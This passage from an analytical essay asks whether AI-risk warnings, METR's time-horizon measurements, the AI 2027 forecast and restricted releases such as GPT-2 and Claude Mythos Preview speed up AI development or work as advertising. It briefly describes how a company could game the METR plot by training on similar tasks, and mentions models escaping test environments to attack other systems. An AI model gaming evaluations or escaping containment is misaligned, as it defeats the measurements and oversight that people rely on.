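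The author did not think seeking public attention had been wrong. The post recommended telling people plainly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and warned against assuming that the argument was won. It also suggested working with researchers who cared more about AI's present harms, partly because those researchers would probably look right in five years.

One reader replied that AI would keep doing impressive things even if the most dangerous systems were decades away, so few people would accuse the campaigners of crying wolf. The author called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader expected the opposite, because useful systems that caused no disaster would make people think AI was harmless.

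So far, the more optimistic reader has been closer to the truth. AI has advanced very quickly, and three years later most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were worried about human survival. Politicians turned against talk of safety for a time, but by late 2026 members of Congress were proposing to regulate the most powerful models.

The post is still relevant to the case for silence because it concerns how much warnings help people prepare. If a badly timed warning makes people doubt the next one, it helps less than it first appears to. A speaker may therefore have good reason to avoid confident dates, even if nobody would found an AI laboratory after hearing them.

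### People who have not acted yet

The best argument that the hazard survives is Bostrom's point that repeating a known idea can still make it more salient. In his example of a group with a hundred possible weapons, the official's speeches help the group choose because it hasn't settled on one yet. Google and OpenAI made their choice long ago, so telling them about AGI again changes little. But many powerful people are still deciding what to do about AI. A finance minister may use a chatbot every day without having considered a national AGI programme. An army, a pension fund or a gifted chemist may likewise know that AI is important but not have changed their plans much because of it.

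Some people also underrate AI because they rarely try it. One forum commenter describes acquaintances who occasionally use a model, remember the worst of five answers and rely on that memory for about a year. The commenter says the only thing that sometimes changes their minds is using a coding agent themselves. A disturbing number of people then fail to think through the consequences, the commenter adds, and once they really believe in AGI, they almost inevitably want to build it. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the hazard may be greatest when a warning comes with a demonstration. A campaigner who shows a minister an agent doing a week's work in an hour may make the minister want to build AGI, even if the campaigner then warns against it.

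Reactions may also depend on the country. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. The main experiments on the wording of AI warnings used American and British participants. Excited audiences might respond to a warning by wanting a national champion, even if the same warning makes nervous audiences want regulation.

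At least one newly informed group, British lawmakers, responded with caution. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) describes how the campaign group ControlAI cold-emailed lawmakers to offer briefings. In little more than a year it briefed over 150, and 112 of them supported its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risks and superintelligence. People had advised ControlAI to play down extinction and talk about current issues, but Alfour concludes that this advice was wrong.

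This is encouraging evidence against Karnofsky's story of the friend who hears only about AI's power, because these listeners evidently understood some of the danger. But the lawmakers had agreed to meet a campaign group, and supporting a campaign is easy. A lawmaker can also want both binding regulation and more public money for AI. The 112 supporters therefore don't rule out the feared reaction, especially among officials who control budgets or armies.

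Attention to AI may still be far from its peak. Jurkovic expects it to "skyrocket" as AI advances, which would make it easier to convince people that safety matters but would also bring polarisation and distracting culture wars. He puts the chance of another incident like the Hugging Face one, in which a real company loses days of work, at 50% by July 2027. If he is right, many people who have so far ignored AGI will soon form an opinion about it. Most of them will be reacting to an incident or a new model, and whoever explains it to them could emphasise either AGI's dangers or its potential rewards.

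### What would settle the disagreement

The careers of recruits could provide the clearest evidence. Programmes such as MATS reject some applicants who are nearly as good as those they accept. If the accepted group later does more capabilities work than the applicants who were narrowly rejected, recruitment is probably speeding AI up. If it does less, the participant who thinks AGI is already widely known is more likely to be right about ordinary recruits. Researchers would need to look separately at the few who found companies or make major technical advances, because an average could hide their effect.

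A historian could test the critic's claim about roadmaps by finding out who first wrote down each of the ideas behind the largest advances since 2022. The critic would be right if people in AI safety repeatedly described the next step before the laboratories started work on it, and if the laboratories' engineers had read those descriptions. But if internal emails showed that the laboratories already had the same ideas, the public versions probably made little difference. The lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI has shown how much such emails can reveal.

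To test for the hazard in governments, a group like ControlAI could brief officials in random order, then compare what briefed officials and those still waiting did about public spending on AI as well as regulation. If briefed officials asked for more safety testing and no more money for AGI, the hazard would look weak even among people hearing the full argument for the first time. If they asked for a national AGI programme, campaigners would have a good reason to stop briefing officials that way, even if their public warnings did no harm.

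## Capability measurements, forecasts and company warnings as advertising

People who already take AGI seriously can still learn from a new figure, date or demonstration. By 2026, people who worried about AI were supplying all three. Researchers measured what models could do, forecasters predicted when models would do more, and AI companies warned about their own products. These publications contain news about AI's power that investors can use as easily as legislators.

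### How METR makes its graph

The best-known measurement comes from METR, Beth Barnes's nonprofit, which tests whether AI systems are becoming dangerous. Its graph plots models' time horizons against their release dates. A model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of finishing a task that would take a person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work on its own.

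According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a METR researcher gives examples. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password is an easy task that takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes several minutes. One of the hardest tasks, repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled part of it, takes an engineer about eight hours.

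METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If *h* is the model's time horizon, *t* is the length of a task and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\right)}$$

When a task's length *t* equals the model's horizon *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. With a horizon of two hours and an illustrative *β* of 0.7, it should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. For an employer who needs 80% reliability, the same model's horizon would therefore be half an hour.

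The graph became famous because the horizon has grown exponentially. In September 2025 Rein said that it had doubled about every seven months for five or six years. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that growth had been faster that year. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. The table's right-hand column converts each estimate into annual growth.

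| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend (Greenblatt) | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 (Greenblatt) | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| First eight months of 2025 (Greenblatt) | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, enlarged set of tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |

The trend is more reliable than any single point on the graph. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal steps on the graph aren't equally hard for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from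 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR had few tasks long enough to measure the leading models precisely. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, pointed out that the best models of that year had horizons of between one and four hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the end of the year, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

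The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. In the original study, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the longer tasks, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been the headline result. It adds that a graph of those results would have had less impact, which is probably true. This is uncomfortable for anyone who publishes measurements as a warning, because the more striking graph impresses investors as well as legislators.

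METR has since tried to measure less tidy work, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says in its full title that these abilities are also "getting harder to measure". One new task was to design an evaluation that METR's own staff would find useful. No AI managed it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks and models from a year earlier clearly below it.

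### What investors did with the graph

In January 2026 Sequoia, one of the best-known venture-capital firms, used METR's work to argue for investing in AI. Sequoia's *2026* told readers that "if there's one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of agents on long tasks. It extrapolated the seven-month doubling time to predict that agents would reliably do a day's expert work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037.

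METR's data don't extend nearly that far. Its longest tasks at the time took people hours, and nobody knows what it would mean to check a century of work automatically. Sequoia did allow for reliability to some extent, since a seven-month doubling time would have brought the 50% horizon to eight hours well before 2028. But its post doesn't mention messy tasks or how few long tasks there were. Thomas Kwa, who co-led METR's original study, has said that hype strips out the graph's caveats, and Sequoia's post is an example.

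The post is good evidence that investors use the graph to persuade people, but much weaker evidence that the graph changed what they invested in. Sequoia already owned stakes in AI companies, including some whose products it praised in the same post, so it had reason to look for a steep curve whether or not METR published one.

The other evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who had built one of METR's tasks, quotes roon, an OpenAI employee known by that name online, calling the graph "a load bearing institution on which our global stock markets depend". This was a joke, or at least an exaggeration, and roon offered no evidence. The essay infers from Sequoia's post that the graph has probably led to more venture funding, because venture capitalists tend to follow one another. *How to game the METR plot* also suspects that the graph has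 influenced big investment decisions, but its author admits they have never been in a boardroom where one was made.

Share prices could provide better evidence. METR usually needs at least a week or two to test a model, so it often publishes its figure some time after the model's release. If the shares of chip makers and AI companies moved in the hours after METR published a surprisingly high time horizon, and not only on the day of the release, the measurement probably moved them. Private funding would be harder to study, but investors' internal memos might show whether they discussed the graph before or after deciding to invest.

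### Whether the graph became a target

Critics also worry that METR has given developers a target. One forum user said the ability to complete long software tasks relevant to AI research was about the last one they would want laboratories to optimise. A reply adapted an old joke about inventors who build what a cautionary tale warned against.

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* compares METR's graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies came to treat Moore's law as a schedule. Each expected to lose to a competitor if it fell behind, so they all invested enough to keep up, and their investment kept the law true. If AI companies treated METR's trend the same way, the graph would help cause the progress it measures.

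*How to game the METR plot* explains how a company could raise its model's score. METR had published descriptions of its tasks, and many in the crucial range were cybersecurity contests or exercises in training machine-learning models. A company could buy training data on similar problems, and because the range had only 14 tasks, solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen the model's horizon. The post doesn't accuse anyone of doing this. It points out that companies were already working on these skills for commercial reasons, which makes it hard to tell whether the graph influenced them.

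A METR employee, speaking personally, reasonably argued that if METR's time-horizon graph were mainly driving investment in self-improving AI, companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents, customers would choose products by time horizon, and leaked plans would set targets such as 16 hours by the second quarter. The employee saw none of this. Someone from a leading AI company added that ordinary users don't know or care about such results, and that the company's interest in long tasks had nothing to do with METR's benchmark.

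Those assurances come from interested parties, but they fit the companies' incentives. A company that sells a coding agent wants it to handle longer jobs, whether or not anyone publishes a graph of time horizons. The comparison with Moore's law is also weaker than it looks, because chip makers used that law to coordinate with suppliers years in advance, and nobody can plan the next doubling of a time horizon that way.

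METR made some choices that limit the advertising. It didn't colour the points by company or publish a leaderboard, and it keeps many tasks private, largely to stop models from training on them. It could also have published less often or sought less publicity, but the employee didn't think that would be worthwhile at present.

### Barnes's case for publishing

Barnes discussed the charge at length with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in June 2025. When Wiblin announced the interview, people most often asked whether it was dangerous to reveal how much AI research a model could do by itself. Barnes said that METR had worried about this a good deal and that her views had changed.

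She used to think that safety progressed at a fixed rate in a race against capabilities, so anything that sped up AI was bad because it left less time. She came to think that awareness of AI drives investment in both safety and capabilities. Some people began to work on safety only after they saw ChatGPT or GPT-4, politicians act only once a problem is fairly obvious, and researchers learn more about safety from better models. She now thinks the amount of safety work done by the time AI becomes dangerous matters more than how soon that time comes.

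Her argument is easy to put into symbols. Let *K* be the distance from today's AI to dangerous AI, *r*<sub>c</sub> the rate at which capabilities advance and *r*<sub>s</sub> the rate of safety progress. The amount of safety work done by the time dangerous AI arrives is

$$W = K \cdot \frac{r_s}{r_c}$$

Publishing a measurement therefore helps if it raises *r*<sub>s</sub> by a larger percentage than it raises *r*<sub>c</sub>. Suppose a field has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and each group's progress is proportional to its size. If a graph attracts 500 people to capabilities and 100 to safety, capabilities advance 5% faster and safety 10% faster. *W* rises by almost 5%, even though five out of six recruits joined capabilities research.

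This is a strong reply to anyone who only counts recruits or dollars, but it depends on the two groups responding as Barnes hopes. If the same graph attracted 1,500 people to capabilities, *W* would fall by about 4%. Also, some preparation takes time no matter how many people work on it. Having ten times as many supporters doesn't get a law passed ten times faster. Barnes answers that early evidence may bring a law forward by more than it brings AI forward.

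She also argued that publishing has little downside because the companies already know what their models can do. They will readily show their results to investors and people they want to hire, so if nobody publishes a measurement, the public and policymakers are the ones who don't learn of it. The METR employee on the forum made the same point about self-improving AI, saying that companies already believe in it and openly aim for it but the public doesn't believe in it, and that METR wants to tell the public what the companies believe.

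Barnes also thought it rather proud to suppose that METR, with about ten researchers, was substantially speeding up companies that spend billions. If it were, it should be able to sell them its evaluations for very large sums. That is reassuring about METR's average result, but an occasional result could still help a developer. In the same interview, she said that METR was as good as the companies, or a bit better, at getting the most out of a model. If so, its published methods could sometimes teach a developer something. She agreed with Wiblin's suggestion that smaller developers might learn more than the leading ones.

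Another argument for publishing applies whatever METR's size. Wiblin pointed out that if a model can already do something dangerous, keeping quiet about it protects people only until somebody else spends a week finding out. Barnes found many of the critics' concerns reasonable but agreed that "security by obscurity" was a poor safety strategy.

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* accepts much of this but disputes who benefits. It argues that the graph is more useful to companies and investors than to the general public, who can judge AI by trying it themselves. It considers governments the best counterexample. The essay recommends measurements that imply something about how AI ought to develop. For instance, a test of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning gives developers who want a higher score a reason to make their models easier to monitor. METR also does this kind of work. Such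 measurements partly resolve the dispute, because nobody minds if they become targets. But a government deciding how urgently to act still needs to know how capable AI is.

### Forecasting a race

A forecast adds a date to the measurement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI and become known for refusing to sign its secret agreement not to criticise it, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. It tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates its own research while a Chinese rival is only months behind. The story has two endings. In one, the company and the government keep racing and the AI kills everyone. In the other, they slow down long enough to regain control, and a small group of people ends up with immense power.

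*AI 2027* states that it is predicting these events, not recommending them. It doesn't endorse many of the choices in either ending, and it aims to start a conversation about how to reach a better one. It is also much less inviting than *Situational Awareness*, which urged the United States to stay ahead, because the racers in *AI 2027* lose everything.

A critic can accept all that and still think the forecast will encourage racing. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that making frightening outcomes seem unavoidable makes them more likely. A would-be builder or investor could also use the earlier parts of the story without reading or believing the ending. It describes how automating AI research could multiply the speed of progress, and has the stock market rising by 30% in 2026, led by AI companies and Nvidia.

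The best-documented reader of *AI 2027* among officials is Vice President JD Vance, who told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then be at the mercy of Chinese AI. He discussed the danger seriously, so he had evidently taken in some of it. But he reasoned about it much as a team does in *Racing to the Precipice*, and he had been talking about AI as a competition before *AI 2027* came out, so the forecast may have informed him without changing his mind.

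Forecasts can also mislead people about how close AGI is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, an extrapolation of METR's trend gave a time horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

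These gaps are very large, but exponential growth can close them quickly. If horizons on real work doubled every four months, a 111-fold gap would amount to about 27 months of growth, and a 33-fold gap to about 20. Naam replies that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that from June to October 2026, though five months is a short time to judge a trend.

On another measure, progress has been faster than in the scenario. In November METR reported how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the finding as a speed-up of about two times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and calls this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The two verdicts are compatible, because AI could double a laboratory's pace by doing many short tasks without being able to do a very long one. But investors can choose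 whichever comparison supports the bet they want to make.

### The forecasters who founded Mechanize

In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* appeared, Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil announced a company called Mechanize. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a forecasting institute that studies trends in AI, and Besiroglu had helped found it. Epoch's donors included Open Philanthropy, which also funded much of the work on AI safety. Erdil later gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

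Mechanize's stated aim was to automate all work. It planned to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents could practise long, messy jobs, and to sell these environments and related tests to AI developers. The founders justified the plan by the size of the potential market, which they equated with total wages, estimated at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who later hosted Erdil's debate, was an investor.

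Many people in AI safety felt betrayed because they had regarded Epoch's research as a public service. Mechanize's founders had heard the whole warning about AI. They had spent years on the arguments, understood the case for danger and disagreed with much of it. They also expected full automation later than most people in Silicon Valley did, so they weren't rushing out of a belief that AGI was imminent.

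The case suggests that measurement can speed up AI by giving people skills, even if its publications persuade nobody. Someone who designs a test of what AI can't yet do learns which abilities are missing and how a computer could check for them, and a company that trains models needs that knowledge. The test and the training environment may even be nearly the same software, producing a score that researchers can use either to evaluate the model or to reward it during training.

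Mechanize probably accelerated AI development only modestly. By 2025 several companies were selling training environments and the large laboratories built their own, so Mechanize's customers could have bought from someone else if it had never started. Donors might ask what a project's staff would be qualified to sell if they left, rather than oppose publishing forecasts altogether.

### "Too dangerous to release"

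AI companies have a more direct interest in advertising. A company can hardly announce that its new model is too dangerous for the public without also saying that the model is very capable. A model that helps criminals break into computers, for example, must be good at finding flaws in software, and many honest customers want that skill.

The classic example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs and mostly make sense. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Newspapers said the company had built an AI too dangerous to release. Some researchers complained that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract attention, and that outsiders couldn't check its claims.

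By August two Brown University graduates had built and released a model of about the same size, using roughly $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. GPT-2 looks harmless now, and people often cite it as a false alarm. OpenAI had also described the delay as an experiment, a way to practise caution before a model required it.

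It is hard to say how much OpenAI gained from its warning about GPT-2. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company that July, but it was buying a long partnership with a leading laboratory and could examine the technology for itself. The publicity made GPT-2 much more famous than a technical paper would have. Whether or not OpenAI intended this, the people involved continued to believe in cautious release. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, two senior staff who had defended the decision, later co-founded Anthropic.

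In April 2026 Anthropic similarly limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including large technology companies, because the model could find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic said it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The organisations were to use the model to repair their software before attackers got anything comparable, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free usage.

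A restricted release doesn't by itself prove that a model is powerful. Economists call an action a signal of quality if it costs the seller of a bad product more than the seller of a good one, as a long guarantee does. Withholding a model does the opposite, because a company with a weak model loses far fewer sales than a company with a strong one. A company can therefore bluff at little cost, and buyers should believe that a withheld model is powerful only if somebody else can check.

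Outsiders could check far more of a company's claims in 2026 than in 2019. Anthropic's partners had the model and could see whether the flaws were real. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model and found that it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three out of ten attempts. This answers the charge of bluffing, but it also makes the advertising better, because a government laboratory had confirmed that Anthropic's product could do something no earlier model had done.

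Within days of the launch, the US Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve met the heads of large banks to discuss the risk the model posed to their systems. Shares in several cybersecurity companies had already fallen in March, when news of the model leaked, presumably because investors thought AI might replace the companies' products.

The effect on Anthropic's own sales is less clear. The public couldn't buy Mythos Preview, and by the week of the announcement Anthropic's revenue was already running at more than $30 billion a year, mostly from models it did sell. Its shares weren't on the stock market until November. The warning may have made customers think more highly of Anthropic's other models, but the company was growing so fast that nobody could isolate the effect.

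### Whether doom talk is marketing

Critics often treat company warnings as a sales technique. *Against credulous AI hype* advises readers to treat a model's release documents as advertising, since each release follows billions of dollars of spending and may attract billions more. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？* ("Is superintelligence near?"), an essay for MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, AI-ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and linguist Emily M. Bender accuse the companies of spending months of 2026 showing off their models' hacking and mathematics. They say the hacking incidents were really security failures, the mathematics was less novel than it seemed, and talk of runaway models lets companies blame their own mistakes on their products.

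They are right that if a model gets out of a test environment, the company that built the environment is responsible. But poor security explains only how the model got the chance to attack other systems, not how it was able to. Their dismissal of the mathematics looks less justified now, because AI solved several famous open problems that autumn.

Defenders of the companies point out that Legg gave his warning at Birkbeck when he had nothing to sell, and that Altman and Musk wrote about the danger in private emails before OpenAI existed. This is good evidence that some founders were sincere. But a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement, and a company may repeat sincere warnings more often when they help its sales.

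Warnings also invite regulation, which companies don't usually want their advertising to do. When Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 to license the most powerful models, critics answered that big companies like rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. The companies' responses to actual bills are better evidence of their motives. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to assess them for catastrophic risks. OpenAI opposed it, although Altman had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier. Anthropic moved from criticism to cautious support after amendments, and Musk backed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. OpenAI's opposition counts against the theory that the warnings were meant to win regulation that favours incumbents. It fits a simpler explanation, that a company will readily warn about danger in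 general but resist particular rules that would bind it.

Anthropic's prospectus is another test, because a company preparing to sell shares has good reason to include whatever investors find attractive. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of controlling AI as mostly routine and plays down the danger "quite a lot". If talk of doom sold shares, we would expect the prospectus to say more about it. Mowshowitz thinks AI may well kill everyone, so he would probably find most prospectuses too optimistic, but companies normally list even remote risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

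The same prospectus put much more emphasis on power. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors therefore got a version of Karnofsky's half-heard message that stressed the prize and the race and played down the danger. This suggests that the critics are right about the motive to advertise but wrong about which part of the message attracts investors, because they pay for the promise of power, while fear brings press coverage.

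### What builders learn from each

People who are already building AI learn different amounts from measurements, forecasts and company warnings. The leading companies learn little about their own models from METR's graph, since they test those models before anyone else can. They do learn how their rivals' models compare on the same tasks, and smaller developers may learn which skills to train. Outsiders such as pension funds and ministers learn the most, because they can't run such tests and can now see the upward trend in one simple line.

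*AI 2027* told the laboratories even less, since they already planned to automate their research and the scenario didn't explain how to do it. But it gave officials who had never considered the idea a reason to fear AI, and it showed them a China a few months behind the United States.

Rivals can learn the most from a company's warning, because it reports something that a real model has done. Mythos Preview showed other developers that a goal was within reach, as the first nuclear explosion did, and they could infer that they were behind, like the rival in Ding's model. They would have learned the same thing a little later if Anthropic had put the model on sale without a warning. The warning therefore contributed to the race mostly by informing rivals sooner, which has to be weighed against the benefit of the flaws that defenders repaired in the meantime.

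METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to a deliberate compromise. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets and prevent the public from checking the reasoning behind a very important claim. The published version is still useful to competitors, because a laboratory that was unsure whether to hand more of its research over to AI can read that doing so seems to have doubled the pace at one of the leaders.
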